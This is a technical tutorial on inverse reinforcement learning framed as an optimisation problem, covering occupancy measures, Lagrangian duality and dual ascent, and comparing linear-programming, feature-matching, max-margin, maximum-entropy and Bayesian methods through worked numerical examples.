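# Inverse reinforcement learning as an optimisation problem: dual formulations, occupancy matching and computational cost

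## Decision processes, occupancy measures and duality

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. The goals are represented by a cost for each action the agent might take. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from these costs and searches for behaviour that keeps the total low. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, but economists already had a closely related approach, called dynamic discrete choice, more than a decade earlier. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures and finds that they have converged on much the same mathematics.

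Inverse reinforcement learning is useful in practice because people can often do a task, or recognise when it is done well, without being able to write down a formula for good performance. Driving is the usual example. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

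Inverse reinforcement learning is a fairly classical optimisation problem. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) showed that, in the most popular form of the problem, the recovered cost is a set of Lagrange multipliers, one for each constraint requiring the learner to visit a situation as often as the observed agent did. Understanding this result requires occupancy measures, which count visits, and Lagrangian duality, which assigns multipliers to constraints.

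### What goes in and what comes out

The main input to inverse reinforcement learning is a set of trajectories, which are sequences of the states an agent visited and the actions it took in them. The literature calls this agent the expert, whether or not it acts well. Human experts often make mistakes, so a method that assumed perfect behaviour would have trouble with most real data.

Some methods also need a model of the environment that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) assumes such a model. Ho and Ermon's learner has no model, but it can try actions in the environment and observe the outcomes. It cannot ask the expert questions.

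Inverse reinforcement learning produces a cost function, a policy, or both, and which of these matters depends on the user. An economist who wants to predict how car buyers would respond to an untried tax needs the cost function, because their past behaviour was a response to the old tax. Someone training a robot may only want the policy. Syed and colleagues return a policy that does at least as well as the expert, up to a small error, without committing to a single cost function. Ho and Ermon point out that researchers judge many cost-recovery algorithms by the behaviour they lead to.

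Behavioural cloning is a simpler option if the goal is only to reproduce the expert's behaviour. It treats the expert's state-action pairs as labelled examples and fits a classifier to them. However, small mistakes take the learner into states the expert never visited, where the classifier has no training examples, and the mistakes compound. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by comparing whole trajectories instead of single decisions.

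### Decision processes and policies

A decision process (short for Markov decision process) has five parts:

- a set of states s;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s,a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a start distribution p₀(s), the chance of beginning in state s;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks the weight of later events.

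"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) includes a reward function in the definition and then drops the assumption that it is known. Leaving the reward out of the definition is a little cleaner, since it is the unknown.

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A policy is stationary if these probabilities stay the same over time, and "policy" here means a stationary policy unless stated otherwise. A policy and the decision process together determine the probability of every trajectory, which is the product of the probabilities of the starting state and of each action and transition that follows.

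A cost c(s,a) is a number attached to each state-action pair, and the expected discounted cost of a policy is

E[ c(s₀,a₀) + γ c(s₁,a₁) + γ² c(s₂,a₂) + … ],

where the average runs over the trajectories that the policy produces. With γ = 0.9, a cost ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its face value. One can also read γ as a 10% chance, after every step, that everything stops. An optimal policy has the lowest expected discounted cost available. Most papers work with rewards, which are costs with the sign flipped, and maximise where one would otherwise minimise. Using costs makes the dual problem below a maximisation, so that "ascent" means going up.

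A small decision process illustrates most of the main ideas. It has one non-terminal state, A, where every episode begins. The action "stay" leads back to A, and "go" ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expert stays with probability 0.5. Half of its episodes therefore consist of a single "go", a quarter of "stay, go", an eighth of "stay, stay, go", and so on.

Suppose staying costs 1 and going costs 3, and let V be the expert's expected discounted cost from A. Half the time the expert incurs a cost of 1 and is back in A one step later, and half the time it incurs a cost of 3 and stops, so V = 0.5 × (1 + 0.9V) + 0.5 × 3, which gives V = 2/0.55 = 3.636. A policy that always goes costs 3, and one that always stays costs 10. The expert's policy is halfway between those two, but its cost is well below their midpoint of 6.5. Expected cost is a nonlinear function of the policy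 because changing what the agent does now also changes how often it acts later. This makes policies awkward variables to optimise over directly.

### Occupancy measures

The remedy is to change variables. The occupancy measure ρ(s,a) of a policy is the expected discounted number of times the policy visits the state-action pair (s,a), where a visit at time t counts γᵗ.

In the example, the expert is certainly in A at time zero, is still there at time one with probability 0.5, and at time two with probability 0.25. Its discounted visits to A add up to

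1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … = 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1/0.55 = 1.818.

Half of those visits go to each action, so ρ(A,stay) = ρ(A,go) = 0.909.

Expected cost is now a plain weighted sum, occupancy times cost:

expected discounted cost = Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s,a) c(s,a).

This follows from summing the costs by state-action pair instead of by time step, so that each pair contributes its cost times its discounted number of visits. With the made-up costs of 1 and 3, the sum is 0.909 × 1 + 0.909 × 3 = 3.636, as before. The total cost is linear in ρ, so the curvature is gone.

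Papers scale occupancy measures differently, and mixing their conventions would cause a tenfold error in this example. Discounted visits over all states sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. State A accounts for 1.818 of them. The remaining 8.182 belong to the "episode over" state, which can be left out because nothing happens there and its cost is zero. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses occupancies that sum to 1, like probabilities. Multiplying discounted visits by 1 − γ converts them to that scale.

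Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. An agent cannot leave a state more often than it arrives there. The exact requirement is a set of flow constraints, one for each state s:

Σₐ ρ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′).

The left side is the discounted visits to s. The right side adds the two ways of getting there, starting in s and arriving one step after being somewhere else. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, call this flow conservation. The comparison with water in pipes works well if a tenth of the water leaks away at every step.

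For state A the constraint is ρ(A,stay) + ρ(A,go) = 1 + 0.9 ρ(A,stay), because only "stay" leads back to A. With the expert's numbers, both sides equal 1.818, since the right side is 1 + 0.9 × 0.909.

Every policy in the example satisfies the same equation, which can be rearranged as ρ(A,go) = 1 − 0.1 ρ(A,stay). This is a straight line, and since neither number can be negative, the valid occupancy measures (ρ(A,stay), ρ(A,go)) form the segment from (0, 1), where the agent always goes, to (10, 0), where it always stays. The expert is at (0.909, 0.909), much closer to the "always go" end even though it chooses both actions with equal probability. In larger problems the segment becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. The polytope is always convex, so the average of two valid occupancy measures is also valid.

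### From occupancies back to policies

A change of variables is only useful if one can change back. Given an occupancy measure, the policy is the share of visits to each state that goes to each action:

π(a | s) = ρ(s,a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s,a′).

In the example this is 0.909/1.818 = 0.5. Syed and colleagues proved in their Theorem 2 that the correspondence is exact, and older textbooks contain equivalent results. Any ρ that satisfies the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of the policy this formula gives. Conversely, any policy's occupancy measure satisfies the constraints, and the formula recovers the policy from it.

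Their proof goes through a stricter set of equations, in which the policy is fixed in advance:

ρ(s,a) = π(a | s) × [ p₀(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′) ].

Separating the visit at time zero from all later visits shows that the policy's own occupancy measure satisfies these equations. It is the only solution because discounting makes the system's matrix strictly diagonally dominant by column (each diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its column combined), and such a matrix is always invertible. If ρ satisfies the ordinary flow constraints and we compute π from it by the formula, the bracket equals the total visits to s, so ρ solves the stricter equations for that π. Since the solution is unique, ρ must be π's occupancy measure. Conversely, summing the stricter equations over actions gives back the flow constraints.

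If a policy never reaches some state, the formula divides zero by zero there, so the policy in that state could be anything. This doesn't affect the expected cost, but it means that occupancy data contain no information about what the expert would do in states it never reaches.

Another limitation is that the map is one-to-one only among stationary policies. Suppose an agent tosses a weighted coin once, at the start, and commits to staying forever with probability 1/11 and otherwise goes at once. Its occupancy is 10/11 (about 0.909) for both "stay" and "go", the same as the expert's, but unlike the expert's, its episodes last either one step or forever. The two agents have the same expected cost under any cost function on state-action pairs, so no such function can distinguish them. Syed and colleagues used the same fact to convert the random mixtures of policies returned by earlier algorithms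 into a single stationary policy with the same value. They average the occupancy measures of the mixture, then apply the formula.

An even mixture of "always stay" and "always go" has occupancy (5, 0.5), so the equivalent stationary policy stays with probability 5/5.5, or about 0.91. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities would instead give 0.5.

Given this correspondence, finding an optimal policy for a known cost becomes a linear program (a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints): minimise Σ ρ(s,a) c(s,a) over non-negative ρ that satisfy the flow constraints. Specialists call this program the "dual LP" because its partner is an older program whose unknowns are the values of states. *Lagrangian Duality in Reinforcement Learning* (Pasula, 2020) works through the same pairing for average rewards. In this pairing, state values are the Lagrange multipliers on the flow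 constraints. Costs are recovered through a different duality, in which they are the multipliers on the requirement to match the expert.

In practice, one estimates the expert's occupancy measure by averaging discounted counts over the trajectories. Suppose the data are four episodes: "go"; "stay, go"; "go"; and "stay, stay, go". The discounted count of "stay" is 0, 1, 0 and 1.9, which averages 0.725. For "go" it is 1, 0.9, 1 and 0.81, which averages 0.9275. These estimates differ from the true 0.909, as expected with four episodes. They satisfy the flow constraint exactly (1 − 0.1 × 0.725 = 0.9275), but only because actions in this example have deterministic outcomes and every episode is complete. With random transitions, an estimate from finite data will generally violate the constraints a little, and no policy can then match it exactly. Cutting long trajectories short also introduces a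 small error. At γ = 0.9, everything after the first 50 steps contributes at most 0.052 discounted visits.

### Duality and dual ascent

Duality is a general way of handling constraints, and a problem that has nothing to do with behaviour shows how it works:

minimise x² + y²
subject to x + 2y = 5.

Substituting x = 5 − 2y solves it directly. The answer is x = 1 and y = 2, with a value of 5.

The dual approach gives up the constraint and charges for breaking it. Let ν be a price per unit of x + 2y in excess of 5. The Lagrangian is the objective plus this charge:

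L(x, y, ν) = x² + y² + ν(x + 2y − 5).

The price is also called a multiplier or a dual variable, and it can be negative, in which case it works as a subsidy. For a fixed price, x and y are free to take any values, and setting the derivatives to zero gives the best choice, x = −ν/2 and y = −ν. Putting these back into L leaves a function of the price alone, the dual function:

g(ν) = −1.25ν² − 5ν.

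For every multiplier ν, g(ν) is never higher than the true minimum. At any point that satisfies the constraint, the constraint term in L is zero, so L equals the objective. Minimising L over all points, including those that break the constraint, can only give an equal or lower value. This is weak duality, and it holds for every problem, convex or not. For instance, g(−1) = 3.75, so we know the objective is at least 3.75 everywhere on the line x + 2y = 5 without having to find a point on it.

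The best of these lower bounds is the maximum of g, which is 5, at ν = −2. This equals the true minimum, so strong duality holds. Strong duality can fail, but Boyd and Vandenberghe explain in *Convex Optimization* that it usually holds for convex problems. They give a standard sufficient condition, due to Slater, that some point in the interior of the problem's domain satisfies the equality constraints and strictly satisfies any inequality constraints. This problem has no inequality constraints, and x and y can be any numbers, so every point on the line meets the condition.

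The size of the optimal multiplier is the rate at which the minimum changes as the required total changes. Here the multiplier has size 2, and raising the required total from 5 to 5.1 raises the minimum from 5 to 5.202, or about 2 for each extra unit.

Dual ascent finds the price by trial and correction. It repeats two steps:

1. Hold ν fixed and choose the x and y that minimise L.
2. Add to ν a step size times the violation, x + 2y − 5.

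If x + 2y comes out too high, the price goes up. If it comes out too low, the price goes down. The violation happens to be the exact slope of g at the current price, so the second step is ordinary gradient ascent on the dual function. As Davenport and Romberg, in *Alternating direction primal dual methods*, note, one climbs because the dual function is concave. Starting from a price of zero with a step size of 0.2, the procedure runs like this:

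| Round | Price ν | x | y | Violation | g(ν) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | −2.5 | 3.75 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | −1.25 | 4.69 |
| 3 | −1.75 | 0.875 | 1.75 | −0.625 | 4.92 |
| limit | −2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

No row satisfies the constraint, because the method approaches the answer from outside the feasible set and reaches it only in the limit. The violation measures how far there is still to go. With a step size of 0.2, the error in the multiplier halves every round. At 0.4 it vanishes in one round, and above 0.8 each correction overshoots by more than the last, so the multiplier diverges.

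Dual ascent also requires a minimiser to exist in its first step. In *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, Boyd, Parikh and colleagues (2011) give an objective that is linear in one of its variables as the standard way for this to fail. Replacing x² with x in the problem above produces a Lagrangian containing the term (1 + ν)x. Unless ν is exactly −1, this term can be made arbitrarily negative, so the Lagrangian has no minimiser.

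Discounting caps the total number of visits, so occupancy measures cannot grow without bound, but a linear objective still causes a milder version of the same problem. For almost any pair of costs, the minimiser on the example's segment is one of its two ends. As the costs change, the minimiser jumps from "always go" to "always stay" and skips the expert at (0.909, 0.909). At the one ratio of costs where the ends tie, every point on the segment is equally good, so minimising the objective does not single out the expert. A strictly convex objective has a single minimiser for each pair of costs, so the right costs also identify the expert's point. Maximum-entropy methods make the objective strictly convex by adding a term that favours randomness in the agent's choices.

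*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms as iterating over two coupled steps. For the classic maximum-entropy algorithms, Ho and Ermon identify these as the two steps of dual ascent. The occupancy measure replaces x and y in the problem above, and the expert's occupancy replaces the 5. The price becomes a table of costs, one for each state-action pair. Each cost rises if the learner visits that pair more often than the expert does, and falls if it visits less often. The first step, which took one line of algebra in the problem above, now requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

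## Choosing what the recovered cost must satisfy

Dual ascent needs an objective and constraints. In inverse reinforcement learning, requiring only that the expert's behaviour be optimal under the recovered cost always allows a trivial solution, a cost of zero everywhere. Every policy then has a total cost of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's.

Ng and Russell treated this degeneracy as a key issue in their 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Excluding the zero reward does not remove it, because under a uniform reward every policy still collects the same amount at every step. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1, which rules out the zero reward but not a uniform one.

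The stay-or-go example has the same problem. Its expert stays half the time, which is optimal only if going costs exactly ten times as much as staying, and at that ratio every policy is optimal.

Researchers have completed the problem in several ways, which differ in what they assume about the expert and in how much computation each cost update takes.

### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell's first algorithm starts from a known deterministic policy and known transition probabilities. Let c be a column of costs, one for each state. Let P* be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows the expert's policy, and Pₐ the matrix when it takes action a in every state. The expert's expected discounted costs from each state, V, satisfy V = c + γP*V, so

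V = (I − γP*)⁻¹ c.

The policy is optimal if no single change of action, followed by a return to the policy, would lower the cost from any state. Taking action a once costs c + γPₐV, while following the expert costs c + γP*V. The term c appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves a condition for every action a:

(Pₐ − P*)(I − γP*)⁻¹ c ≥ 0.

Cevher (2020), in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the proof in terms of rewards. The matrix multiplying c is known, so these are linear inequalities in c, one for each state and action.

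Zero satisfies all of them. Ng and Russell therefore look for the cost under which the expert's action beats the second-best action by the widest margin, summed over states, minus a penalty on the size of the costs:

maximise Σₛ minₐ [(Pₐ − P*)(I − γP*)⁻¹ c]ₛ − λ Σₛ |c(s)|
subject to the inequalities above and |c(s)| ≤ c_max,

where the minimum runs over the actions the expert does not take in state s. Without the bound c_max there would be no maximum when λ is small, because doubling every cost doubles every margin. The penalty favours costs that are non-zero in only a few states. Minima and absolute values are not linear, but adding an extra variable for each of them turns the whole thing into a linear program.

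Suppose the expert in the example always goes, and attach the costs to actions. Going costs c(go), and staying once before going costs c(stay) + 0.9 c(go). The margin is therefore c(stay) − 0.1 c(go), and it must not be negative. If no cost can exceed 1 in size, the answer depends on the penalty:

- with λ below 0.1, staying costs 1 and going costs −1;
- with λ between 0.1 and 1, staying costs 1 and going costs 0;
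- with λ above 1, both cost 0.

The behaviour is the same in all three cases, so only λ causes the differences, and too large a λ brings back the zero solution. For the original expert, which mixes the two actions, the margin is at most zero, so any positive penalty selects the zero solution.

The linear program contains no planning problem, because one matrix inversion covers all the inequalities. But it assumes that the expert is optimal and that the expert's action is known in every state, while real data are usually a limited set of trajectories. Ng and Russell also gave an algorithm for such data. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this algorithm compares the expert with a growing collection of policies, and that each new policy requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, calls this version an important first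 step but not very practical.

More recent versions also relax the assumption that the expert is optimal. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a program that lets the expert's action fall short of the required margin for a penalty. Kim and colleagues set a tolerance for how far the expert's total may be from the best available. In the example, costs of 1 and 3 give the expert a total of 3.636 when the best policy achieves 3, so they are admissible at any tolerance of 0.636 or more. Each additional demonstrator adds a constraint, which can only shrink the set of admissible costs. Someone has to choose the tolerance, and it means little until the scale of the costs is fixed, because halving every cost also halves the gap.

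### Matching features

An algorithm may not need to find the right cost to perform as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, c(s,a) = w · φ(s,a), with unknown weights w. For a driver, the features might record whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane.

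The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted sums of its features:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀,a₀) + γ φ(s₁,a₁) + γ² φ(s₂,a₂) + … ] = Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s,a) φ(s,a).

The weights are constant, so they factor out of the sum, and the expected discounted cost of the policy is w · μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal costs for every w. If their feature expectations differ, some choice of w gives them different costs, such as the difference between the two feature expectation vectors.

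An approximate match gives an approximate guarantee. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

| w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert) | ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖.

Suppose the two features in the example count stays and goes, so that the expert's feature expectations are (0.909, 0.909). A learner that stays with probability 0.52 has feature expectations of (0.977, 0.902), a distance of 0.069 from the expert's. If staying costs 1 and going costs 3, the cost vector has length 3.16, and the inequality limits the difference between their total costs to at most 0.217, compared with an actual difference of 0.048.

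The expert doesn't have to be optimal, and the learner does about as well as the expert did, mistakes included. Matching the expert does require a good estimate of the expert's feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng give a worst-case bound on how many trajectories are enough. For two features between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, a cost within 0.1 of the expert's and 95% confidence, the bound is about 175,000 trajectories. It grows only slightly faster than linearly with the number of features.

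The guarantee also depends on having the right features. If the true cost at each step differs from the best weighted sum of features by up to some error, a policy's total discounted cost can be off by up to 1/(1 − γ) times that error. At γ = 0.9 this factor is 10 for each policy, so two policies with identical feature expectations could differ in total discounted cost by as much as 20 times the per-step error.

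The outer variable here is w, and the inner problem is to find an optimal policy for the current w, which requires either a model or access to the environment. The final weights may not mean much, because once the features match, every weight vector assigns the learner and the expert the same cost, and matching alone cannot determine which vector is better. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's true reward. Many policies may also match the expert's features, since large problems have far more state-action pairs than features.

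### Maximum-margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted a cost that they could hand to a robot's route planner. They start with a loss, L(ρ) = Σ l(s,a) ρ(s,a), that measures how far a policy departs from the expert's. On a map, it could be the number of places the planner visits that the expert did not. The expert must then be cheaper than every alternative by at least the alternative's loss:

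cost(expert) ≤ cost(ρ) − L(ρ) + ζ for every valid occupancy measure ρ.

The slack ζ ≥ 0 allows the constraints to be violated, and the method minimises ½‖w‖² plus a multiple of the average slack over the training examples. The more a route differs from the expert's, the more its cost must exceed the expert's. Setting every cost to zero is therefore penalised, because it requires slack equal to the largest loss.

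If the expert always goes, as before, and each discounted stay has a loss of 1, then always staying has a loss of 10. With no slack, the costs must therefore satisfy c(go) ≤ 10 c(stay) − 10. The smallest such costs, measured by their squared length, are 0.99 for staying and −0.10 for going.

There is a constraint for every possible policy, but only the tightest one matters. The inner problem finds it by minimising cost minus loss. This is an ordinary planning problem with the cost of each state-action pair reduced by l(s,a), which by design makes the wrong actions more attractive. The outer step then raises the weights on features that the resulting policy accumulates more of than the expert does, lowers them on features it accumulates less of, and shrinks all the weights slightly towards zero.

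One can also write the problem as a single quadratic program, whose size grows linearly with the number of state-action pairs and examples. Ratliff and colleagues preferred the iterative version because it can use a fast specialised planner such as A*. With a small constant step size, the iterative version quickly gets close to the minimum but may not settle there. Shrinking the steps over time makes it converge, but more slowly. In one experiment, they trained on example paths in one region of a map and tested on another. The planner kept to the road when trained on examples that did so, and took more hidden routes when trained on examples that avoided exposure.

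The method needs a model to plan with, and works best when the expert is clearly better than the alternatives. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that there is often no cost that makes the observed behaviour both optimal and much better than everything else. The expert may make mistakes, or the model may leave out something that the expert responds to. The slack keeps the program solvable in these cases, but the solution may not be informative. In the example, the original expert takes both actions, so a loss that is zero for the expert's actions is zero for every action. Zero cost then satisfies every constraint without slack.

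### Maximum entropy and likelihood

Ziebart and colleagues predict how often the expert will follow each trajectory, instead of requiring the expert to be optimal. Among the distributions over trajectories that match the expert's feature expectations, they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random. When actions have deterministic outcomes, each trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(−cost). Two trajectories with the same cost are equally likely, and a trajectory that costs 1 more than another is about 37% as likely.

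By duality, the weights that produce the match also make the observed trajectories most probable, so one can treat the problem as maximum-likelihood estimation. Environments with random transitions need a variant, maximum causal entropy, which Gleave and Toyer described in 2022 as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

The data can now contradict the hypothesis of zero cost. In the example, an agent that faced no costs and only wanted its present and future choices to be as random as possible would stay with probability 0.84, because staying gives it another choice to make. The expert stays with probability 0.5, which is evidence that staying costs something relative to going. This is the first of the methods to learn more from the original expert's mixture of actions than that the two actions are tied.

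The outer variable is again a set of weights. The inner problem is to find the stochastic policy that the current weights imply and compute how often it visits each state. The original algorithm uses a known model for this. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses maximum entropy rather than margin-based, Bayesian or adversarial methods because it handles imperfect experts and stochastic environments.

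However, the model only allows for mistakes that are less common the worse they are. If an expert has a bad habit, the method will tend to treat it as a preference. Kim and colleagues raise this objection to likelihood methods in general. They prove that, with several imperfect demonstrators, there are datasets on which every reward in their admissible set is nearly right while a maximum-entropy estimate stays wrong by a fixed amount. Their method needs valid bounds on how suboptimal each demonstrator is, which may be hard to get.

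### Bayesian inference

The methods so far return one cost. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return a probability distribution over costs. They start with a prior, which could be uniform or could favour costs that are close to zero in most states, and update it using a model of the expert's choices. Let Q*(s,a) be the lowest expected discounted cost available after taking action a in state s. The expert is more likely to choose actions with a low Q*:

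P(a | s, c) = exp(−α Q*(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(−α Q*(s,a′)).

The number α represents confidence in the expert. At α = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as α grows its choices approach the optimal ones. The posterior probability of a cost is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of all the observed choices under that cost.

The four episodes from the previous section contain three stays and four goes. With α = 1, a cost of zero makes both actions equally likely at every choice, so the probability of the data is 0.5⁷, or 0.0078. If staying costs 1 and going costs 3, then Q* is 3.7 for staying and 3 for going. The expert should then stay 33% of the time, and the probability of the data is 0.0073. If both actions cost 3, the probability is 0.00019. The seven choices are fairly strong evidence against the third cost but barely distinguish the first two, and a single best estimate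 would hide that ambiguity.

A distribution over costs can still lead to a single policy. A fixed policy's expected cost is occupancy times cost. This is linear in the cost, so its average over the posterior equals its value at the posterior's mean cost. The policy with the lowest expected cost is therefore the optimal policy for the mean cost, as Ramachandran and Amir prove. They also show that Ng and Russell's linear program finds the most probable cost under a Laplacian prior, if the expert is optimal and its policy is fully known. They prefer the mean to the most probable cost because the posterior usually has several peaks.

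The main disadvantage is computation. The outer variable is a whole distribution, and evaluating any candidate cost means computing Q*, which is a full planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, moves between neighbouring costs and keeps the same policy until it stops being optimal, at which point a few steps of policy iteration usually repair it. This still scales poorly. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer Q* directly and then derive the cost from it, which takes one step per state-action pair:

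c(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ E[ minₐ′ Q*(s′,a′) ].

They approximate the posterior with Gaussian distributions instead of sampling from it, and theirs is the first Bayesian method to learn from raw pixels, in two Atari games. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses uncertainty estimates to decide which demonstration to request next, and found those of an earlier approximate method unreliable. Bajgar and colleagues suggest this is because the earlier approach they describe keeps only a single estimate of Q*, which makes its distribution over costs too narrow.

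Ziebart and colleagues have a separate objection to the choice model. Suppose three equally good routes connect two places, and two of them share their first road. The model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. On the way back, the junctions come in a different order, so the probabilities change. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

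### Which to use

Ziebart and colleagues compared three of these approaches on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 7,403 trips for testing. They measured the percentage of each real route's distance that the predicted route shared. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, maximum-margin planning gave 75.3%, the choice model from Bayesian inference gave 77.3%, and maximum entropy gave 78.8%. These differences are statistically significant but not large. The test used the choice model without a full posterior, so it doesn't measure the value of knowing the uncertainty.

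| Method | Outer variable | Inner problem | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's linear program | Cost of each state | None, after one matrix inversion | Optimal, full policy known | Known |
| Feature matching | Feature weights | Optimal policy for the current weights | Any | Known, or access to the environment |
| Maximum-margin planning | Feature weights and slack | Optimal policy for cost minus loss | Close to optimal | Known |
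| Maximum entropy | Feature weights | Random policy and its visit counts | Noisy | Known in the original algorithm |
| Bayesian inference | Distribution over costs | Q* for each candidate cost | Noisy, with an assumed α | Known in the original algorithm |

Maximum entropy is a sensible default for human data because it tolerates mistakes, gives a single policy and keeps the feature-matching guarantee. Ng and Russell's linear program makes more sense when the "expert" is the output of an optimiser on a small, known problem, because its assumptions are then true. Maximum-margin planning suits someone who already has a fast planner and good demonstrations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends margin methods when one reward is clearly better than the alternatives.

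Bayesian inference is worth the extra computation if the uncertainty will affect a decision, such as whether to collect more demonstrations or how cautiously a robot should act. People who need the cost itself, not just a policy, have reason to be careful with all of these methods, because Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

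## Deriving cost recovery as the dual of occupancy matching

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is the dual of the problem of finding an occupancy measure equal to the expert's. The only solution to that problem is the expert's occupancy measure, which is already given. The Lagrange multipliers on the equality constraint are unknown, and they are the costs to be recovered.

### Causal entropy

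Causal entropy is the expected discounted sum of the randomness of a policy's action choices:

H(π) = E[ −log π(a₀ | s₀) − γ log π(a₁ | s₁) − γ² log π(a₂ | s₂) − … ].

With natural logarithms, a choice between two equally likely actions adds log 2, or 0.693, to the causal entropy, and a choice whose outcome is certain adds nothing. The expert in the stay-or-go example makes 1.818 equally likely choices after discounting, so its causal entropy is 1.818 × 0.693 = 1.260.

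Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) proposed this objective in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* for agents that discover the outcomes of their actions only as they act. "Causal" means that a choice can depend on the states the agent has already seen, but not on later ones. They prefer the most random policy, the one with maximum causal entropy, because predicting with it minimises the worst-case log-loss when an adversary may pick any behaviour that fits the observed features.

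Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole trajectories equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's transitions, so when outcomes are random, maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. For example, an agent might choose between an action with only one possible outcome and an otherwise identical action with two equally likely outcomes. Maximising trajectory entropy makes the three possible trajectories equally likely, so the agent takes the second action two thirds of the time, whereas maximising causal entropy makes it take each action half the time.

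Causal entropy is also easy to write in terms of occupancies. Each visit to a state-action pair contributes −log π(a | s), and π(a | s) is the pair's share of the visits to its state, so

H̄(ρ) = −Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s,a) log( ρ(s,a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s,a′) ).

The bar only marks that the argument is an occupancy measure. For any policy, H̄ of its occupancy measure equals H of the policy.

### The multipliers are costs

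Write ρ_E for the expert's occupancy measure. The primal problem is:

minimise −H̄(ρ) over valid occupancy measures ρ
subject to ρ(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every s and a.

The flow constraints that define a valid occupancy measure stay in force throughout, and only the matching constraints get prices. Let c(s,a) be the price per discounted visit in excess of the expert's. The Lagrangian is

L(ρ, c) = −H̄(ρ) + Σₛ,ₐ c(s,a) [ ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a) ].

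The sum of c(s,a) ρ(s,a) is the expected discounted cost of a policy with occupancy ρ, if c is the cost function. The multipliers therefore enter the problem exactly as costs would. Minimising over ρ and maximising over c gives the dual, which in terms of policies is

maximise over c: ( minimum over π of −H(π) + Σ ρ_π(s,a) c(s,a) ) − Σ ρ_E(s,a) c(s,a).

This is the usual definition of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and Ho and Ermon start from it. The inner minimum is a reinforcement learning problem with a bonus for randomness. The outer maximum selects a cost that is low for the expert and high for other policies.

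The constraints already determine ρ, so the entropy term has no effect on the primal solution, but it does determine the multipliers. If the objective were zero instead of −H̄(ρ), every cost under which the expert is optimal would be an optimal multiplier, including a cost of zero everywhere. Ng and Russell had to work around this degeneracy.

The entropy term also sets the units of the recovered cost. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) multiply entropy by a weight β. Doubling β doubles every recovered cost and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

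### Convex in occupancies, not in policies

An equality constraint in a convex problem has to be linear, and matching the expert's visits is a linear constraint on occupancies but not on policies. Suppose an agent can reach a room only by turning left at two junctions in a row, and must get there a quarter of the time to match the expert. It could always turn left at the first junction and turn left at the second a quarter of the time, or the reverse. Averaging these two policies gives a 5/8 chance of turning left at each junction, and so a 39% chance of reaching the room. Averaging their occupancy measures instead keeps the chance at 25%.

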